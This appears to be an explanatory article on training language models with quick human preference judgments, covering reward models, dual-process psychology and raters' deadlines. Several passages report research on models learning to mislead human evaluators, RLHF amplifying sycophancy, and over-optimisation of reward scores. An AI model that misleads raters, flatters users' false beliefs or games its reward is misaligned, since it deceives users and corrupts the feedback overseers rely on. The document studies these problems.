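# Quick human judgments as training feedback for AI systems, and the mental shortcuts they may reward

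## What does it mean to train an AI system on quick human reactions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful or well-phrased answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns many such preferences into a training signal. Raters, who may be paid workers or ordinary users, might choose between two answers, give a star rating or click a thumbs-up, any of which can take only a few seconds. Some researchers worry that such quick judgments reward length, confidence, polish or flattery, and that models trained on them learn to give answers that make a good first impression.

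Suppose a rater has one minute to compare two explanations of why the glass in old church windows is often thicker at the bottom. One runs to five paragraphs with neat headings and confidently says that glass is a liquid and has crept downwards over the centuries. The other says in two sentences that the panes were probably uneven from the start, and that glaziers may have tended to set the thick edge at the bottom. The short answer is right, but a rater who has heard the story about flowing glass and has no time to check it may well choose the long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists both a preference for fluent wrong answers and a tendency to see longer answers as more helpful among common errors in preference data. That raters make these errors does not show whether the one-minute limit contributes to them.

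### From a click to a trained model

Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions. They have it write two or more answers to each of many prompts and ask raters which is better, a choice called a preference comparison. Raters often use a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter on how developers collect these choices, that developers commonly reduce the scale to a winner and a loser before training. The resulting data doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, or a choice made after ten seconds of reading from one made after ten minutes. Both answers may also be wrong, in which case the rater has only picked the less bad one.

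The developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. They fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices. The link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

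If the reward model gives the long answer about glass a score of 2 and the short one a score of 1, then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula predicts that 1/1.37, or about 73%, of raters will prefer the long answer. The prediction would be the same for scores of 12 and 11, because only the difference counts. For equal scores the formula predicts an even split, and for a difference of 3 it predicts that about 95% will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

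Fitting works in the other direction, inferring scores from choices. If 73 of 100 raters picked the long answer, the score difference that best fits their choices is about 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to each recorded choice. With a difference of 1, this value is 0.31 for a rater who picked the long answer and 1.31 for one who picked the short answer, so surprising choices change the scores more. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so if most raters pick the wrong answer about glass, a reward model that fits their choices well has to score that answer higher.

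Training a reward model on clicks on single answers requires a different method, since there is no losing answer to compare each one with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions of people using its chatbot. An answer counted as 1 if the user left a heart and as 0 otherwise, and the reward model learned to predict the probability of a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one, so the team raised the share with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Most of the zeros presumably come from people who read the answer and moved on, so they are weak evidence of what those people thought of it.

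Finally, the developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give the usual objective. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average score − τ × drift from the starting model

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the old ones, and the developers choose the value of τ. They include the penalty because a reward model is reliable, at best, on answers like those that raters compared. As the model moves away from such answers, training may turn up strange ones that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A larger τ keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits what it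 can learn. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using a method called direct preference optimisation. This method rests on the same formula, so it gives no protection against raters' mistakes.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that turns a raw language model into a product. For mathematics and code, developers can reward a model when a program confirms its answer, and elsewhere they often replace the rater with an AI judge. Liu and colleagues see automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, because these checks don't measure tone, style or much of what people mean by "helpful". However, raters often have little more than an impression to go by when they judge those same qualities.

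### What people want, what they say and what the reward model predicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), who tested evaluators under time limits in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between the quality of an answer, raters' opinions of it and the reward model's score. For a factual question, developers want the correct answer, and the usual way to establish it is to ask experts who have no time limit. That is too expensive to do at scale, so developers collect individual raters' judgments, typically made under time constraints. Asking raters about every output during training would also cost too much, so developers train the AI system on the reward model's predictions of what raters would say.

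In the church windows example, the short answer is the desired one, but raters given a minute each might prefer the long one 73 to 27. The reward model may reproduce that split, or it may overstate or understate the raters' preference for the long answer.

A model may pad its answers because of a flaw in its reward model, even if the raters were careful. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after randomly swapping the winner and loser in a growing share of them. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Raters' taste for length can't explain that rise, because swapping half the labels at random erases any preference the raters expressed. Something in the reward model or its training led it to favor longer answers when the labels gave no guidance.

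### Fast and considered judgments

A definition of "quick" should not assume that quick judgments rely on mental shortcuts. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected fast and slow judgments of the same questions, which they distinguish by how long a judgment takes and whether the person uses outside information. By their definition, a fast judgment takes roughly 30 seconds or less, while a slow one may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion. They deliberately leave the underlying mental process out of the definition and point out that a fast judgment can rest on quick analysis.

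A fast judgment is one that a rater makes in little time and without outside checking. A considered judgment comes after the rater has had time to think, check, discuss or see the consequences. The 30-second figure can vary with the task, since a minute is plenty for judging a greeting but very little for judging a contract.

One practical advantage of this definition is that a developer can record how long a rater took, extend a deadline or supply a search engine, whereas nobody can tell from a click whether the rater reasoned or followed a hunch. The definition also leaves open whether fast judgments are worse. A materials scientist would correctly reject the story about flowing glass in five seconds, while someone else could think about the two answers for an hour without looking anything up and still choose the wrong one.

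Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for video lectures. The student can reject an inaudible or off-topic lecture at a glance, and would reach the same verdict after more thought. Finding out that a well-presented lecture is full of errors might take five hours of tracing its sources. Clicks and likes can therefore be a good guide to many lectures, but a bad one when the quality of a lecture's presentation doesn't match its accuracy.

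### Which errors cancel

Raters in a hurry will make more mistakes, but that alone need not do much harm. Suppose 80 of 100 raters would choose the correct one of two answers if they had time to check. If hurrying makes 20 raters stop reading and click at random, the 80 who still read supply about 64 votes for the correct answer and the other 20 supply about 10, for a total of 74. The correct answer still wins, by a smaller margin. Asking more people makes this result more secure. With 100 raters, chance typically moves the share of correct votes by four or five percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than half a point.

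Suppose instead that haste leads half of the people who would have chosen the correct answer to choose the longer one. The correct answer's share then drops from 80% to 40%, so most people choose the longer answer. With 10,000 people, we could measure that 40% very precisely, but the larger sample wouldn't bring it closer to 80%.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that rating errors affect the reward model less as labels accumulate, provided the errors are independent and centred on a stable preference. A persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the raters never influence each other. They hypothesize that strain on raters who work under distressing conditions could cause such a shift, but they do not measure the effect. A deadline that applies to every rater could plausibly work in the same way.

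Some evidence suggests that unreliable ratings err more in one direction than the other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters who were less consistent with themselves gave ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent ones. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since a careless rating of an extremely harmful prompt can be far too low but hardly too high. Inconsistent raters are also not necessarily hasty ones. Still, it would be unwise to assume that careless errors are spread evenly in both directions.

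### The claim and its two rivals

The worry about quick feedback depends on three claims all being true. The first is that raters give their feedback hastily. The second is that haste makes them rely more on surface cues, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, which they notice immediately but which are only loosely related to quality. The third is that optimising a model on this feedback amplifies the bias.

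Paid raters may take more care than critics suppose. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the comparisons for the most popular models, but also that this work is among the most opaque parts of the procedure, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

Saying that haste makes raters prefer long answers is a stronger claim than saying that raters prefer long answers. It requires that the same people, judging the same answers, would care less about length if they had more time. If they like length just as much after an hour, the preference is real but haste does not explain it.

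Optimisation can only amplify what the reward model has learned. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, training strengthens a model's tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, and they trace that tendency to a bias already present in the learned reward. When the score is an imperfect measure of quality, the usual danger is over-optimisation. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes this as quality first improving and then declining while the score keeps rising.

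Two other causes would produce much the same symptoms. One is that raters lack the knowledge to check the output, so more time would not help them. Someone who cannot read code can study a program all afternoon and still have only its neatness to judge by. Wen and colleagues expect a gap to open between what is correct and what looks correct as models take on harder tasks.

The other is that raters have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research which found that people readily answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In one dataset of chatbot ratings, they found a person who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They accept that most people's preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better than another.

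An experiment by Wu points the same way, though less clearly than it first appears to. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI answers, then explained their choice on a new page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the answer they had rejected instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Weak preferences would explain that, but so would haste, if participants had barely read the answers. The explanations overlap, since Ghafouri and colleagues list time pressure among the things that encourage snap judgments.

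In principle, more time would distinguish raters who were rushed from those who lack the expertise to judge and those who have no real view. With an hour and a search engine, a rater who was merely rushed when comparing the two answers about church windows would probably switch to the short one. A rater who cannot follow the physics may stay with the long one, and needs an expert's help more than extra time. A rater with no real view might pick one answer today and the other next week, and should perhaps have had the option of saying they had no preference.

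## What does psychology establish about fast and slow judgment?

The idea that people in a hurry rely on surface cues owes much to dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that divide thinking into two types. Type 1 processing corresponds roughly to intuition and Type 2 to reflection. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous as System 1 and System 2. Leading dual-process theorists reject the popular version of the theory, in which intuition is fast and unreliable while reflection is slow and accurate, but they disagree about what should replace it. The effect of a deadline on raters is therefore harder to predict than the popular version suggests.

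### Two types of thinking

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish two types of thinking by whether they need working memory, the limited mental workspace in which people hold and combine information. Type 1 processing, such as recognising a friend's face, makes little use of working memory and is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it. Type 2 processing depends on working memory and lets people reason about a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. A rater might think, "Suppose glass really does flow. Then Roman glasses should have sagged by now," and begin to doubt the long answer about church windows.

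Evans and Stanovich leave speed out of this definition. They treat speed and accuracy as two of several features that tend to accompany a type but need not. With enough practice, a skill that once took effort becomes Type 1, so an experienced programmer may spot a familiar bug at a glance. Type 2 processing can be quick and casual, and it sometimes produces wrong answers.

In Evans and Stanovich's default-interventionist theory, Type 1 processing quickly supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing sometimes overrides it. People tend to avoid mental effort, so they often keep the default. They are less likely to rethink an answer that feels right, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A rater with ten spare minutes may therefore not use them if the wrong answer looked clearly better at first.

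People can also save effort by answering an easier question in place of a harder one, which is called attribute substitution. A rater who can't easily tell whether an explanation is accurate may instead judge whether it looks thorough. How much this matters depends on the environment. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it contains useful cues that people have learned through practice, and nobody exploits those who rely on them. They call it hostile if the cues are poor guides, or if someone arranges them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Length may be a fair sign of effort in a student's essay, but it is a poorer one in a language model's answer, because the model can write five paragraphs about as easily as two sentences.

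### The bat and the ball

A well-known puzzle illustrates how a default answer can go wrong. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, then

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

so 2x = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents.

On the default-interventionist account, people who solve the puzzle first think of 10 cents, then notice the mistake and correct it. For a long time, psychologists had little direct evidence for this sequence. They knew that correct answers to such puzzles tend to take longer, and that people reason less accurately when they have only two seconds. But Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that both findings would also hold if successful reasoners worked out the right answer without ever considering the wrong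 one.

Bago and De Neys tested the order with a two-response design that Thompson and colleagues had used. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and took as long as they liked to give a final answer. The earlier studies had only asked for a quick first answer, so some participants may have stopped to think. Bago and De Neys therefore ran four experiments. The first answer was limited only by the instruction to be quick in one, by a strict deadline in another, by a second task that occupied working memory in a third, and by both the deadline and the second task in the last.

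Some of their problems were like this one. An event has 995 IT technicians and 5 professional boxers, and all you know about one person there is that they are strong. Is this person more likely to be a boxer or a technician? A technician is more likely, although strength fits the stereotype of a boxer. Even if all 5 boxers are strong and only one technician in ten is, the event has about 100 strong technicians, so the chance that the person is a technician is about 95%.

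Bago and De Neys found that people frequently gave the right answer straight away, which counts against the idea that people usually reach it by correcting a wrong one. These answers were quick and given with high confidence, which makes guessing less likely, though a guess between two options is right half the time. The results hardly changed when the researchers added the deadline and the second task. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used the same design in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem and again questioned whether sound reasoning requires people to correct their first intuition.

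Most first answers can still be wrong. Suppose that, of 100 people, 70 are wrong both times, 20 are right both times and 10 go from wrong to right. Two-thirds of those who end up right were right at first, but 80 of the 100 first answers were wrong. *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019) reports experiments in which most participants kept getting such problems wrong even after practice and feedback.

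Rating an AI system's answers also differs from solving a puzzle like the bat-and-ball problem, which contains everything a person needs to solve it. A rater comparing two accounts of church windows may need a fact that neither mentions. The two-response results are therefore better evidence about the value of thinking longer than about the value of checking facts.

### What makes people stop and think

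De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, uses these results to reject the assumption that people can reach some answers only through reflection. De Neys also objects to the assumption on logical grounds. If only reflection could produce the answer "5 cents", someone who had thought of "10 cents" would have to reflect to discover the conflicting answer, but would have no reason to reflect until they had discovered it.

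In De Neys's revised model, both answers can come to mind as intuitions, and people start to reflect when the two are about equally strong. If I₁ and I₂ are their strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, the person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and reflection begins when U reaches a threshold. Let the threshold be 0.6, and take a rater who has a strong feeling that the long answer about glass is better (0.9) and a vague memory that flowing glass is a myth (0.3). U is 0.4, so this rater picks the long answer without further thought. If the memory were stronger (0.7), U would be 0.8 and the rater would stop to think. Thinking then changes the strengths of the intuitions, and it ends when U falls back below the threshold. It need not end in the right answer, since people sometimes use the time to find reasons for the answer they already favour. De Neys offers the formula only as one possible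 way to express the idea.

In this model, intuitions get most of their strength from practice. Adults have used fractions since school, so some of them can sense at once that 995 technicians outweigh a stereotype about boxers. Valerjev and Dujmović (2023), in *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, suggest that a professional statistician would have a stronger intuition of this kind than the average person. A materials scientist's quick rejection of the story about flowing glass could work the same way.

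Valerjev and Dujmović also found that people can be slow for reasons other than careful analysis. They described someone as, for example, very tall and very intelligent, and asked whether this person was more likely to be a basketball player or a mathematician. The group contained equal numbers of each, so participants had only stereotypes to go on. In the second of two experiments, participants took longer and felt less confident when the stereotypes favoured different answers. The first experiment showed no such effect, possibly because the overall pull towards one answer differed between the conditions. A long response time may therefore mean that a rater had two conflicting hunches.

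### Are there really two types?

Some psychologists would drop the distinction. Keren and Schul argued in 2009 that the features of each supposed system do not reliably occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer calculated in 2011 that six either-or features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, could combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but that only two of these combinations should ever occur if the features always went together. Evans and Stanovich reply that no dual-process theorist they know of has claimed that all the features always go together. They argue that only the defining features have to hold without exception, and that hardly any psychological theory could pass such a strict test.

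Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also argued that intuition and reflection both follow rules, so a single theory can cover them. Evans and Stanovich accept that rules can describe both, but reply that the two could still depend on different mental mechanisms. As evidence that the mechanisms differ, they cite brain imaging, correlations with intelligence, and, most relevant to raters, experiments with deadlines.

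Many of those experiments use arguments like these two. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, does it follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes? If no millionaires work hard and some rich people do, does it follow that some millionaires are not rich? The arguments have the same form, and neither conclusion follows. Across three experiments, 71% of participants accepted the argument about cigarettes, but only 10% accepted the one about millionaires. People judged the logic partly by whether they believed the conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. Other researchers found that a tight deadline or a memory task increased belief bias and reduced logical accuracy. Evans and Stanovich point out that random guessing would have reduced belief bias as well as accuracy, since people who guess accept believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often.

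These results are good evidence that haste can push judgments in a particular direction. They are weaker evidence for the existence of two kinds of thinking, because someone with only one kind might also give more weight to whatever comes to mind first when rushed. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, suggests that their model closely resembles the single-process theory they oppose.

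Melnikoff and Bargh renewed the criticism in 2018. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) cites them among critics who object that speed and effort do not reliably occur together and reveal little about the underlying process. Evans and Stanovich had already conceded part of this by leaving speed out of their definition, but that makes it harder to tell from behaviour which type of thinking someone is using.

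Forst and Glöckner had 128 participants each make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' forecasts and how often each expert had been right. They told about half the participants to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the rest to take their time and reflect. If reflection were a separate process from intuition, the reflective group should have relied more on step-by-step rules, such as following the most reliable expert. The researchers found no sign of this. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was one in which a person weighs all the forecasts together until one option wins. The reflective group nevertheless made better choices. At least in a task this simple, people can benefit from more time without switching to a different kind of thinking.

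### What a deadline can show

Deadlines may make people rely on intuition, but they may also make people misread the question or click at random. The direction of the change can help separate these effects. When there are two options, random clicks pull the results towards 50%, so they can't explain a move away from it.

Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, ran four experiments in Sweden, the United States and Austria with about 1,700 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a gamble, for example between winning 40 Swedish kronor for certain and a 50% chance of winning 100. Other choices involved losses. Some had to answer within 7 seconds, while others had to wait 7 or 20 seconds before answering. The table gives the share of choices in which people took the gamble.

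| Choices | Forced delay | 7-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gains, all four experiments | 67% | 61% |
| Losses, all four experiments | 46% | 53% |
| Losses, US experiment only | 54% | 63% |

Random clicking might explain the change for gains, which is towards 50%, but it cannot explain the change for losses in the US experiment, which is away from 50%. Kirchler and colleagues also estimated noise separately and found more of it under the time limit.

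In one of the Austrian experiments, forcing people to wait apparently made them gamble less to avoid losses, while hurrying them made no difference. This experiment included a third group, who could answer whenever they liked. Faced with losses, this group gambled 45% of the time, the same as the group with the 7-second limit, while the group that had to wait gambled 40% of the time. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of waiting for an effect of haste. Seven seconds may be plenty for a simple gamble, and a fixed limit has little effect on anyone who would have answered within it anyway. An earlier pair of experiments by Kocher and colleagues, with 176 and 95 participants, found that people took fewer risks with losses under a 4-second limit than with no limit.

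Results on moral choices are also mixed. Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, preregistered an experiment with 1,500 people, meaning that they committed to a plan before collecting the data. In one choice, participants received 10 units of money either way and decided whether a stranger received 10 or 18. Those with a 7-second limit chose equality more often than those who had to wait. Time pressure made no detectable difference to answers about practices that many people find repugnant, such as selling kidneys for transplant. The researchers also told one group to answer as fast as possible and the other to think carefully, so the instructions may have contributed to the difference in the money choices.

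Occupying people's working memory may make them less attentive to the experiment. In a preliminary study by Persson and Tinghög, 41% of participants with a memory task failed an attention check, compared with 22% of participants without the task. The researchers found no significant effects of the task on people's choices, but thought the data too poor to interpret.

Across many studies, limiting deliberation has modest effects on average. De Neys cites a large study of classic reasoning problems in which such limits reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%. A meta-analysis of experiments on generosity and cooperation found that these limits increased prosocial choices by about 3 percentage points. De Neys also accepts that no deadline can guarantee that people are using intuition alone, because dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds reflection takes. Developers can therefore learn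 from these experiments how people's answers change when they have less time, but not which mental process produced them.

### Counting arguments

Raters are often more like people deciding whether an advertisement or a political speech convinces them than like people solving puzzles. In the 1980s, psychologists developed two influential models of how people make such decisions. In Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people either examine a message's content or use simple rules, such as trusting a likeable speaker. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is similar. Petty and Briñol explain in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* that a message can persuade people whether they think about it a lot or a little, but the processes and consequences differ. *How research on persuasion can inform dual-process models of judgment* (2023), a reply to De Neys, points out that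 these models predate his criticisms of dual-process theory and often avoid them.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) had students read a message from a likeable or unlikeable person who gave either two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss the topic later, so they had a reason to read carefully. They changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, whether or not the writer was likeable. Students who expected to discuss a different topic changed their opinions more when the writer was likeable, regardless of the number of arguments.

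In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a proposal that either would or would not affect them personally. The number of arguments had more influence on students the proposal would not affect, and the quality of the arguments had more influence on students it would affect.

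People can respond to a longer list of arguments either because they have weighed each one or because the list looks impressive. The two studies therefore need not conflict, even though more arguments swayed the careful readers in Chaiken's experiment and the less involved readers in Petty and Cacioppo's. A rater may prefer longer answers for either reason. Adding weak material would help to distinguish the two, since padding should do little to persuade someone who is reading closely.

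In both experiments, the psychologists varied how much the topic mattered to the reader, not how much time the reader had. A paid rater with no interest in the topic might therefore be swayed more by the number of reasons than by their quality, even with plenty of time.

People also tend to believe statements that are easy to process, a property psychologists call fluency. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about half the time. Familiarity can have a similar effect. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) that repeating a false statement made it seem truer,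 even to people who knew the correct answer. That may be part of why the story about flowing glass sounds right to someone who has heard it before. Neither experiment tested well-written prose, so it is an extrapolation to conclude that polished writing makes an AI system's claims more believable.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far, we have assumed that the rater already has a view, which haste or lack of interest might distort. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when people form it only once asked, and a different question can produce a different preference.

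Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this with gambles in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). A typical pair was a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but named a higher price for the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The usual explanation is that people think mainly about the odds when they choose and about the prize when they name a price.

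*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an experiment that is closer to the way people rate AI systems. Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of the two offered an average of $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a flaw, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they have another to compare it with.

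Raters could treat two AI answers in the same way. Suppose one answer is tidy but leaves out half of what the user needs, and the other is complete but has a clumsy opening. Users who see only one answer may give the tidy one a thumbs-up because they don't realise anything is missing, and may be put off the complete one by its opening. A rater who sees both can spot the gap much more easily and may well prefer the complete answer. Training on thumbs-up clicks would then reward the opposite answer from training on preference comparisons, even if no rater had hurried.

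## How quickly and how carefully are the training judgments made?

The evidence on whether raters hurry is patchy. Developers of current models publish little about how long raters spend on each comparison. Much of what outsiders know comes from an early research paper, contract workers' accounts and a few experiments on people recruited online.

### Seconds, minutes and deadlines

One of the experiments that established RLHF relied on very fast judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on contractors' comparisons of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. At that pace, the 700 comparisons for a robotics task took between 35 minutes and an hour.

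Three to five seconds is about long enough to watch both clips, so judgments made in that time are less hasty than they sound. Text takes longer to judge. In one recent study of chatbot comparisons, a prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a rater needs about a minute and a half to read them once, before checking anything.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless clicks by fitting their reward model as if raters had a 10% chance of answering at random, however obvious the choice. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so the predicted share of raters who agree never exceeds 95%. This adjustment accounts for errors that are equally likely to favor either clip, but not for a shared preference for, say, the flashier one.

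Some of the most detailed reports of deadlines for chatbot raters concern Bard, the Google product that became Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported from internal documents that raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, on subjects ranging from medication doses to state laws. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, but did not "need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one worked example, an answer that misdated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* by five years was excused because the error was minor for someone asking who Jackson was.

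Other accounts give similar times. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports a range of 60 seconds to several minutes, citing an Insider report. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), a Google rater with ten years' experience describes having two or three minutes for tasks that take ten minutes to verify. Raters could return a task if they had too little time, but an automated system could lock them out for working slowly or returning too many tasks, and they might then go days or weeks without paid work.

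Google told Alba that, contrary to workers' claims, software did not automatically flag slow raters. It also said that some workers may have been rating tone and presentation rather than accuracy, and that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". If so, the deadlines may have affected Bard's testing more than its training. Test results can still influence which version of a model a company releases.

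Time targets were still common two years later. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task.

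Some workers told interviewers that they were not paid for time beyond the target. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, someone who spends ten minutes on a task that pays for five earns $7.50 an hour. The survey's organisers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, and the respondents included content moderators as well as chatbot raters, so the percentages may not hold for raters in general.

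Employers also set accuracy targets. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had to maintain a 97% accuracy rate, while the company limited how many questions they could ask each other. An accuracy target gives workers a reason to slow down, but only to avoid mistakes that a checker would catch.

Much less is public about the raters behind today's leading models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model came with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Outsiders also don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people rather than AI judges. Salomons's *digital boss* (2026) describes AI training tasks that the system reassigned if a worker ran over time, but this is one person's experience. Conditions probably vary widely.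 Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and more for specialists such as lawyers and programmers. A developer paying that much presumably wants careful work, but also has a reason to limit the time spent on it.

Developers may also be in a hurry, because they want comparisons of their current model's answers, which are more useful for training it than comparisons of other models' answers. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the supplier delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. But the supplier can meet such a schedule by hiring more raters, so a tight schedule doesn't necessarily mean that raters hurry their judgments.

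### Paid raters, visitors and users

Developers also collect judgments from people who have no deadline. The table compares paid raters with visitors to public comparison sites and with users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot.

| | Paid raters | Visitors to comparison sites | Users who click a thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Often a target or limit, from a minute to an hour or more | Their own choice | Their own choice |
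| Incentive | Pay and continued access to work | Curiosity and free use of the models | Little beyond the wish to react |
| Ability to check | Depends on expertise and the time allowed | They know what they meant to ask, but perhaps not the answer | The same, but they usually see only one answer |

On compar:IA, a French government site, a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 2026, or less than one vote per visitor. Visitors need no account and receive no payment, so they have no financial reason to rush. But the quickest way to see the models' names is to vote without reading the answers properly. Teachers also use the site in class, and their students may be less interested than someone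 who came with a question.

People who click thumbs up or thumbs down have even less reason to deliberate. But they can run the code or try the recipe before they click, which a paid rater with three minutes often can't. They also know what they wanted, which can be a drawback if they wanted agreement. Lambert says it is an open question whether someone other than the prompt's author should judge the answers, to avoid sycophancy.

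Paid raters often judge answers to strangers' questions on unfamiliar subjects. According to Android Authority, GlobalLogic used to tell reviewers of Gemini's answers to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that Google changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to judge the parts they understood.

### What raters read

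A deadline limits how long raters can take, but doesn't determine how they use the time. To study this, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of prompts and answers so that people had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people online to compare ten pairs of answers each. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, which came from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train an early assistant. The researchers asked participants to read carefully and let them re-read anything, but paid everyone a flat $3, so faster readers earned more per hour.

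In 54% of trials, participants returned to a passage they had already left. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. De Langis and colleagues say that participants rarely revisited the prompt, though they revisited the rejected answer about as rarely. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers suggest that this was a final check before submitting, but participants might also have been looking for reasons to support a choice they had already made.

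Participants often stopped before the end of an answer. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one, mostly in the later parts. Stopping early can be sensible, for example when an answer addresses the wrong question, but a rater who does so will miss an error in the last paragraph of an answer that starts well. Lambert lists a related problem in preference data called prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much.

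Participants who disagreed about a pair of answers read them more slowly, averaging 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading may not have caused the disagreement, since close calls can both take longer and divide opinion. Participants who disagreed were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, although re-reading in general was associated with higher agreement. The share of words that participants uncovered made no detectable difference to agreement.

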